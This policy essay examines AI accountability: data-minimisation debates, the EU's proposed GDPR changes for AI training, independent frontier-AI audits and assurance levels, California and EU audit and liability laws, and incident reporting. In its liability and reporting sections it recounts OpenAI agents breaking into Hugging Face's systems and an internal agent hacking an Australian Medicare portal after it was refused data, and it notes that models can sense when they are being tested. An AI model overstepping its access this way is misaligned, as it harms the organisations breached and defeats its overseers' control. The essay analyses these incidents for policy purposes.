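AI developers object that strict limits would make their work impossible. The privacy lawyer D. Reed Freeman Jr. said in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025) that "You can't train" if a state lets companies use data only for the purpose for which consumers provided it. Freeman would rather regulate specific harms, such as improper use of AI in hiring or lending. Calli Schroeder of the privacy group EPIC replied that developers who don't select their data end up training on conspiracy theories, stolen information and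 errors. That is a good argument for selecting data carefully, but a careful developer could still want an enormous amount of personal data.

CIPL offers a more moderate version of the developers' case. It is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, and its funders include the firm and more than 85 member companies, many of which would benefit from looser rules. In *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle*, it argues that minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires, which may be millions of items, and was never a cap on volume. Several regulators agree. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, says that minimisation does not rule out large datasets, and two German state authorities say it is not a command to use less data. Developers may also need sensitive data to check a system for bias.

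CIPL would have organisations apply a test with five steps:

1. Define the system's purpose and how to measure success, for example by accuracy or fairness.
2. Consider less intrusive methods, such as artificial data, and explain why they are not good enough.
3. Show that the purpose requires this amount and these types of data, by checking how the results change with less and whether the gains from more level off.
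4. Keep the data only as long as the system needs them.
5. Decide who is responsible for the assessment, and repeat it as the system changes.

Applied honestly, this test would catch some real abuses. The Dutch citizenship indicator would have failed at step 2, because the tax authorities could have checked for lawful residence, the actual condition for the benefit. CIPL gives a similar example, in which a pharmaceutical company running a study related to prostate cancer asked to process the records of all active patients at the participating medical centres. The regulator, the CNIL, refused because most of those patients did not have the disease.

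The test is much weaker for frontier models. CIPL says that developers cannot foresee every useful purpose of a general-purpose model, and that data which seem unnecessary at first may later prove essential. It therefore wants purpose and storage limits to be flexible too. But a developer could say the same about any data at any time, so step 4 would have little effect. The UK's privacy regulator, whose guidance CIPL quotes, takes the opposite view that organisations should not process more data just because they might be useful later. As a safeguard, CIPL says developers should record why they are keeping each category of data and review the reasons regularly. Since the developer would write both the reasons and the review, this protects people only if someone outside the company reads them.

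CIPL makes a stronger argument when it warns against deleting data too quickly. A developer that finds bias in a model may need the original training data to correct it. Records can also serve as evidence. The Dutch regulator, for example, needed database searches that an official had deleted.

### The EU's proposed changes for AI training

The EU is now deciding how freely AI developers may use personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One of them, Article 88c, would have stated in the GDPR that companies can process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of "legitimate interest". This ground allows a company to use data without consent if it has a legitimate reason and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Many developers already rely on it for training, but whether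 the law allows this is disputed.

National governments at first opposed the new article, in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September their draft mentioned legitimate interest for AI only in a recital, which explains a law but sets no rule itself. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) argued that this would not give businesses enough certainty. On October 21 the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed on a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88bis.

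KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article from a German AI news site, describes the Council's text. Developers could rely on legitimate interest, but people would keep the right to object, and safeguards would apply whatever the legal ground. A new exception would cover sensitive data, such as health records, that end up in a training set incidentally, but not data collected deliberately. Developers who found incidental sensitive data would have to delete them or, where that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This is far milder than the Everalbum order, because developers could keep the model.

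The Council left the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names and similar details. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. A developer that buys a pseudonymised dataset might therefore be able to train on it without the GDPR applying.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. The Austrian privacy group noyb calls it "digital expropriation", and its founder, Max Schrems, says in noyb's *AI* (2026) that the profits of AI companies would typically override people's right to privacy. The group reads the article as presuming that the company's interest prevails, and points out that the safeguards mentioned in the text already apply under other articles. KIberblick argues that companies would still have to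 weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the legitimate interest ground requires it. On either reading, a legal ground for processing does not remove the separate duty of data minimisation. But the main protection left to individuals would be the right to object, which is the reliance on individual control that Solove criticises. People who have never used a company's AI product may not know that the company has their data.

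The Council's position is not law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though Germany's known objections included the cookie rules and the lack of a prior impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament, the Council and the Commission then have to negotiate a final text, and the current GDPR rules continue to apply to AI training until they agree on one.

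## The case for independent audits

The Council's text would let a developer keep sensitive data that it cannot delete, as long as the data stay out of its model's outputs. A regulator or customer who can only use the finished product would struggle to tell whether the developer had met that condition. Most of AI companies' safety claims are similarly hard to verify, and supporters of independent audits want a qualified outsider to check them on everyone else's behalf.

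In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed proposal for checking the companies that build frontier models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start their argument from a conflict of interest. The developer that has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release is also racing its competitors to release it. They warn that safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of what can happen when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work.

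Some of the evidence is secret for good reasons, so publishing all of it would not solve the problem. For example, an exact description of how a safeguard detects requests for help with a biological weapon would help people get around it. But if the company publishes only a summary, the public has to trust that summary. An auditor can read the confidential evidence under a non-disclosure agreement and publish a conclusion. Financial auditors already work this way, as do the "clean teams" that examine a company's confidential records before a merger and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

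Audits could also help careful developers. At present, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. If audits let customers and insurers tell the two apart, the careful developer would benefit from what it spends.

There is some evidence that outside checks improve AI systems, but not much. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The rest of the case relies mostly on comparisons with aviation, food safety and finance, including cases where audits failed. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and Brundage and colleagues use them to show what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would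 probably gain work if audits became normal.

Some of the companies that would face audits now want them to be compulsory. In 2024 the developer Anthropic expected a legal requirement eventually but wanted to experiment first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models, with the power to block a release. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes this change. A company that already submits to outside tests has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same, but the reason is also fair, because optional audits impose a cost only on the companies that accept them.

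### Who orders the check

The word "audit" covers several kinds of check, which differ mainly in who orders them. In an internal review, a company's own staff examine its system. They know it best, but they are judging their employer's work.

A company can instead hire an outside auditor and negotiate the terms. Most outside assessments of frontier models that used confidential information have been voluntary arrangements like this, under private contracts that neither regulators nor the public usually see.

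A third possibility is to require audits by law. Illinois was the first US state to do this for frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed an act in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year from January 1, 2028 to audit their compliance with it. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the preceding year, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

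Researchers, journalists and ordinary users also test systems without asking the company. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. After adjusting for earlier crimes, age, sex and whether defendants did reoffend, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher risk score for any future crime, and 77% more likely to get one for violent crime. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed it.

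### From scope to publication

An accurate audit can still mislead if its scope is badly chosen. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole. An auditor might approve a developer's main chatbot while a riskier version runs inside the company, or test a model shortly before the company connects it to new tools. A company that commissions an audit can steer it towards its safest product, while a law can fix the scope in advance. Uninvited testers choose their own questions, but they can only test products they can access.

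The auditor also needs criteria for judging the system, which can come from the law, good industry practice or the company's own safety policy. Illinois relies heavily on the company's policy. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for its frontier models, and the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The act lists subjects the framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the assessment of catastrophic risks, but a developer that promises little on each subject may still find the audit easy to pass.

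Business groups have focused their criticism on independent audits. In a letter to California legislators, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it had no comprehensive audit procedures or robust rules for auditors' conduct. This is a good objection to requiring safety certificates right away, but it applies less to checking whether a company did what it said it would do.

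The kinds of audit differ most in access. Internal reviewers may be able to see everything. Commissioned auditors see what their contract allows, and in December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models had no more access than an ordinary user. In Illinois, auditors will have a right to all the materials reasonably necessary for their work. Uninvited testers usually have only the system's outputs. That was enough for ProPublica, which didn't need to know how COMPAS calculated its risk scores to compare them with what defendants later did. But outsiders can't answer some questions. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out, anyone can check a calculator's sums, but it is nearly impossible to work out from an admissions algorithm's decisions how much weight it gives to essays, grades and other activities.

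An auditor may rerun the company's own evaluations to check the results, attack the system as a criminal would, or interview staff about how they made a decision. Internal teams can test all the time, whereas most outside assessments of frontier models have been one-offs. But an outside auditor can test the model on questions the company couldn't prepare it for, if the auditor keeps them private and runs them where the company cannot watch. Even then, some models now pick up signs that they are being tested.

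When the auditor writes up the findings, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors. But a company that is paying for the audit, and may commission the next one, has more influence at this stage than a company under investigation by a newspaper. A good report lists what the auditor could not examine, because a clean result means little if the auditor saw only a small part of the company.

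Somebody has to act on an audit's findings. In the 1980s an audit of American Airlines' booking system, which other airlines also used, found that it always put American's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. During a congressional investigation, the airline's president did not deny this and defended the preference as the reason for creating the system. Regulation eventually dealt with the problem. Internal reviewers can often get a fault fixed fastest because they work alongside the engineers, but they cannot overrule managers who want to keep the system as it is. A legally required audit can bring in a regulator with the power to overrule them, provided the regulator reads the report.

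Uninvited testers are the most likely to publish their findings, since they usually test in order to publish. ProPublica's findings, for example, led to a re-evaluation of the use of COMPAS. Internal reviews mostly stay inside the company, and whether a commissioned audit is published depends on the contract. Illinois compromises by letting the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access the audit report and requiring the developer to publish a high-level summary on its website.

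### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit that finds no problems is more reassuring if the auditor examined the developer thoroughly, so Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. They define frontier AI auditing as work in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a public chatbot from the outside counts as an assessment rather than an audit.

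The proposal covers companies that build general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available and that keep their model weights private. It leaves out companies that only use such systems, so a bank that screens borrowers with a frontier model would need a separate check. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the system
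- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Independent auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a well-behaved model offers little assurance if thieves can copy it and remove its safeguards.

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

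| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with the option of switching off some safeguards; a limited set of internal documents | Can find glaring problems, but relies heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing records; interviews with staff across the company | Can find negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
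| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Can find most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Should withstand well-funded, determined attempts to cheat |

The two lowest audit levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, support different conclusions. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 auditor also checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

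AAL-3 removes most of the need to trust the company. The auditor would track how the company uses its computing power, which could expose a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. AAL-4 borrows from arms control. The paper suggests AAL-4 may one day be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to exploit any weakness.

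The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These could be, for example, companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. The paper leaves open who should have to meet the higher levels.

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was within reach. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. It expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could help with the access that AAL-2 requires. The paper judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. It estimated that, with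 large investments, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. Some of the necessary tools had been tested only in small trials. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had tried out software that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but not yet on a full-sized commercial system.

The paper's very uncertain estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is therefore about the price of one AAL-2 audit.

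Accountants know that the public tends to believe a clean audit rules out fraud, when the auditor has promised much less. The scale helps because a "limited assurance" label makes this misunderstanding less likely. But the levels rank audits by how thoroughly the auditor worked, and too few audits have taken place for anyone to know how many faults each level would miss.

The scale also cannot prevent an audit from going out of date. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools in an afternoon, and the paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends a thorough check once or twice a year for slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and software to monitor the rest. A yearly audit like the one Illinois requires suits the slow-changing matters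 much better than the fast-changing ones.

### California's auditor laws

California instead began by regulating the auditors. Legislators had tried several times to make audits compulsory. An early version of the state's 2025 law on frontier models required a yearly audit, but the final text did not. Another bill, AB 1018, which would require audits of systems that make consequential decisions, was still waiting for a Senate vote in July 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct an audit, what standards they must follow, and how to keep auditors independent and competent.

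On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills meant to supply such rules. SB 813 covers expert auditors called independent verification organisations. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up the process for designating them. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. In writing its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is free of control by the companies it assesses. An assessed company may pay the organisation market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Designated organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance,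 and the agency must create procedures for suspending or removing them.

AB 1405 applies more widely. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a journalist who tests a product's outputs would probably not have to register.

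Registered auditors must tell the agency which state laws they audit under, which standards they apply, and what basis they have for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency will publish this information and take complaints of misconduct. Each audit report must set out:

- the scope, the results and the evidence for them
- measures that would reasonably correct each deficiency, where appropriate
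- whether the company followed its own safety standards, if they are within the scope
- the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's access.

Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. They may not assess their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the final law does not. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the rules on reports and independence. An auditor that breaks the law gets a chance to correct the violation before it can lose its registration. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general.

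The requirement to list gaps in access may be the most useful of these rules, because it makes it harder to present a narrow audit as a thorough one. However, the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Registration also does not guarantee quality. Auditors describe their own methods, and the state must announce that registering them is not an endorsement.

Neither law requires companies to undergo an audit. Under SB 813, developers and deployers do not have to hire a verification organisation or have an audit to operate in California, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Other laws can still require audits. The July text of SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots, included a compulsory yearly audit. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots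 and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), so operators of these chatbots may now have to undergo one.

Early versions of SB 813's AI provisions gave developers a strong incentive to seek certification voluntarily. They let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged their property, the developer could use the certificate as an affirmative defence, a ground for escaping liability even if the rest of the claim was true. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Legislators then removed the presumption as well. In the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm, so the court decides how much weight to give it.

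The shield would have created demand for auditors but also rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the losses from a bad certificate. With the shield gone, a developer has less reason to pay for an audit that no law requires. It might still want one to reassure customers or to show a court that it took care.

The legislature also dropped a plan for a seven-member commission that would have written two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and one for exceeding its safety requirements. The Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could have expertise in medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. In the final version, the agency consults working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more knowledge, but it also gives the companies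 a say in choosing the standards that auditors will apply to them.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI also called them a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement. A draft federal bill released in June 2026 would require licensed verification organisations to audit large frontier developers twice a year.

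### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a requirement that sounds stricter. Before a developer puts a high-risk system on the market, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. If the developer later changes the system substantially, it has to repeat the assessment. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 at the earliest.

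However, the Act prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas it lists as high-risk, including education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Under this procedure, the developer carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that it designed the system as documented.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. A developer in this area must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national government has approved, unless it has fully applied the official European technical standards. In that case, it can choose internal control instead. Notified bodies can examine the training and testing data, and they can ask for access to the model itself if other means of checking prove insufficient. AI in products such as medical devices counts as high-risk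 only if product law already requires an outside assessment, which then covers the AI requirements too.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which require developers of the most capable ones to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A frontier model does not have to go through conformity assessment just because it is powerful. Illinois requires an auditor for the largest frontier developers, while the EU requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for regulated products. Neither requires an independent audit of an ordinary hiring or credit-scoring tool, though New York City does for some hiring tools.

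Self-assessment under the Act is still more than a voluntary internal review. The developer must keep documentation, regulators can demand to see it, and a false declaration breaks the law. The Dutch benefits model would probably have counted as high-risk, because it helped decide who kept a public benefit. The tax authorities built it, so they would have assessed it themselves. They would have had to document how they trained and tested the model, which would have given investigators the records that were missing for the years before March 2016. But no outsider would have had to read those records before the model began to score families.

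## The case for liability, incident reporting and other duties to answer for harm

Even a careful auditor will miss some faults, and anyone injured by one will need compensation. Supporters of accountability mechanisms want the law to settle in advance who pays. They argue that the company should pay for any harm its AI system causes, because it profits from the system, knows it best and can do the most to make it safer. If the injured person bears the cost instead, the company saves money on safety at that person's expense.

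A liability rule sets only the consequence of failure and lets the company decide how to prevent it, whereas Colorado's August draft told companies how to train a reviewer and what the reviewer had to consider. Under a liability rule, the company can test more, offer fewer features, add a human reviewer or decide not to release the product. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators, argues that ordinary negligence law already works this way, because the prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a direct financial reason to test and monitor what they sell.

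The argument assumes that developers can find out what their systems do, but they sometimes find out late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that its own agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). Supporters can reply that OpenAI was still better placed than anyone else to watch its agents, and that having to pay for the damage would give it a reason to watch them more closely.

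The duties to pay, report and explain serve different people. Payment compensates the injured person, a report lets others guard against the same fault, and an explanation informs the person affected or the public. A company can fulfil one duty and neglect the others. For example, an airline that refunds a passenger may never have to tell anyone why its chatbot gave the wrong advice.

### What an injured person has to prove

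Suppose an app uses AI to advise people with diabetes on their insulin doses. It tells a user to inject far too much, and she ends up in hospital. If she sues for negligence, she has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused her injury. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the version that usually applies to products, she still has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect injured her.

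Opaque systems make all of this harder to prove. The evidence of carelessness is in the developer's training and testing records, which she cannot see. To show a defect, she may need to reproduce the bad advice, but the app may answer differently next time, or the developer may have updated it. The developer may suggest another cause, such as a blood sugar reading she mistyped. If the app runs on another company's model, each company can blame the other. Hiring an expert to investigate may cost more than she stands to win.

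Porcaro would make it easier for injured people to claim compensation by treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, an existing category in American law. A builder who uses dynamite, for example, has to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls even if he set the charge carefully, and the neighbour does not have to find a defect in the dynamite. Porcaro argues that advanced AI also creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. The category fits an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers better than it fits an insulin app, because courts usually reserve it for unusual activities that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Courts also developed it for physical damage, while the OpenAI agents are known only to have taken data.

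Strict liability has gained some powerful sympathisers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). The Trump administration has embraced liability in general as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Eastland expects conflict over who pays.

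The main objection to liability is that it may deter useful products. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. Both effects are plausible. A developer that gives its model away has no revenue from it to cover claims and cannot recall the copies. If developers have to pay for their customers' mistakes, they might prefer to run the same kinds of businesses themselves.

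The objection that liability can deter companies from making useful products has a precedent. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several American manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault. This shows that lawmakers can protect a useful product and still compensate the people it injures. But the fund covers only a list of recognised injuries, and nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose AI model.

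### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen a form of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and the 1985 law it replaces continues to cover older products. AI developers count as manufacturers, according to a recital summarised in DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). So does a company that sells somebody else's system under its own brand. If a faulty AI model inside the insulin app caused the injury, the user could claim the full amount from either the app's manufacturer or the model's developer.

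The directive also makes her case easier to prove:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
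3. If the app was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption, but this will be hard if it cannot show how it tested its app, so it now has a reason to keep good records.

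Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a fault probably arose after they sold the product. A software manufacturer loses this defence if the fault came from an update or the lack of a necessary safety update while it still controlled the software. When courts assess whether a product was defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning after release.

Another defence may help frontier developers more, because they often cannot predict everything a model will do. It covers faults that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. However, the test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own failure to find the fault. The test also takes account of what becomes known while the developer still controls the product. Member states may withdraw this defence for specific categories of products if the public interest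 justifies it.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property and data that people use for work. It also does not cover discrimination, the refusal of a loan or a job, or a purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will have to pay if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. The directive would therefore have done little for the Dutch families, whose main loss was financial.

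It would not have helped Hugging Face either, because companies cannot claim under it. Even a private person's claim might fail if the harm came from a model the developer was still testing, since manufacturers are not liable for products they have not put on the market or into service.

People rarely sue over small harms, even when many people suffer them. The directive helps a little by letting someone else bring a claim on behalf of several injured people. It also abolishes the rule that injured people must bear the first €500 of any property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). But people who don't know that an AI system caused their loss are still unlikely to claim. Some will also have to wait for their governments to put the directive into national law. On December 4, Januschewsky wrote that Austria's parliament had not yet received the bill to do so.

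The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to cover some of the missing cases. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. A job candidate could have used these rules in a discrimination claim if national law allowed one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

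Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn liability proposal back. In a debate in October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, which would close the gap for unreleased models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, another Socialist, discussed with Jahangir how to divide responsibility among the several companies behind one AI product. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied in the debate that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That answers the concern about preventing harm but not the one about compensation, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to it.

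### California's ban on blaming the AI

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight for his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The advice was wrong, and the airline refused the discount. It argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

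California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The law applies to simple hiring tools as well as frontier models. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

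AB 316 does not create strict liability, so the injured person still has to prove negligence or another recognised wrong. The defendant can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the blame. A September 2025 amendment clarified these points, which answers much of the objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association. They feared that courts might exclude any evidence about an automated system.

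But these permitted defences may let companies make the banned argument in other words. A company cannot tell a California court that its AI agent acted alone, but it can say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) says it is unclear how courts will apply the ban, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The Senate briefing found no case in which a defendant had won with the banned argument, so the law mostly guards against a future problem.

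Moffatt's case also shows why so few people sue over small losses, since he had to go to a tribunal to recover a few hundred dollars. Courts are expensive for the public too, and the Senate briefing puts the staff cost of one eight-hour court day in California at about $10,500. Fixed damages can make a small claim worth bringing. SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, lets people sue if an operator's violation harms them, and its 2025 text set damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The damages still have to be large enough to justify the trouble of suing, and some harms will always be too small to pursue.

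### The Medicare portal breach and the duty to report

Nobody can sue over an incident they have not heard about. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal version of an OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

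The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily inbox check. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

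The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider making such disclosure compulsory, with deadlines. The government has accepted all the recommendations and is planning an AI safety regulator that could impose financial penalties, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Developers would have to notify the government quickly of incidents such as "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI has apologised, but it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

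A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, the agency would have heard at least 26 days sooner, and with a 15-day limit, at least 14 days sooner. Neither rule would have sped up discovery, because both start only at discovery. To shorten that part of the delay, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents. The law would also have to name a recipient who reads reports at once, rather than an inbox that someone checks once a day.

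California, New York and the EU already have reporting laws, though not all of them apply yet:

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
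| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | Much the same incidents as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
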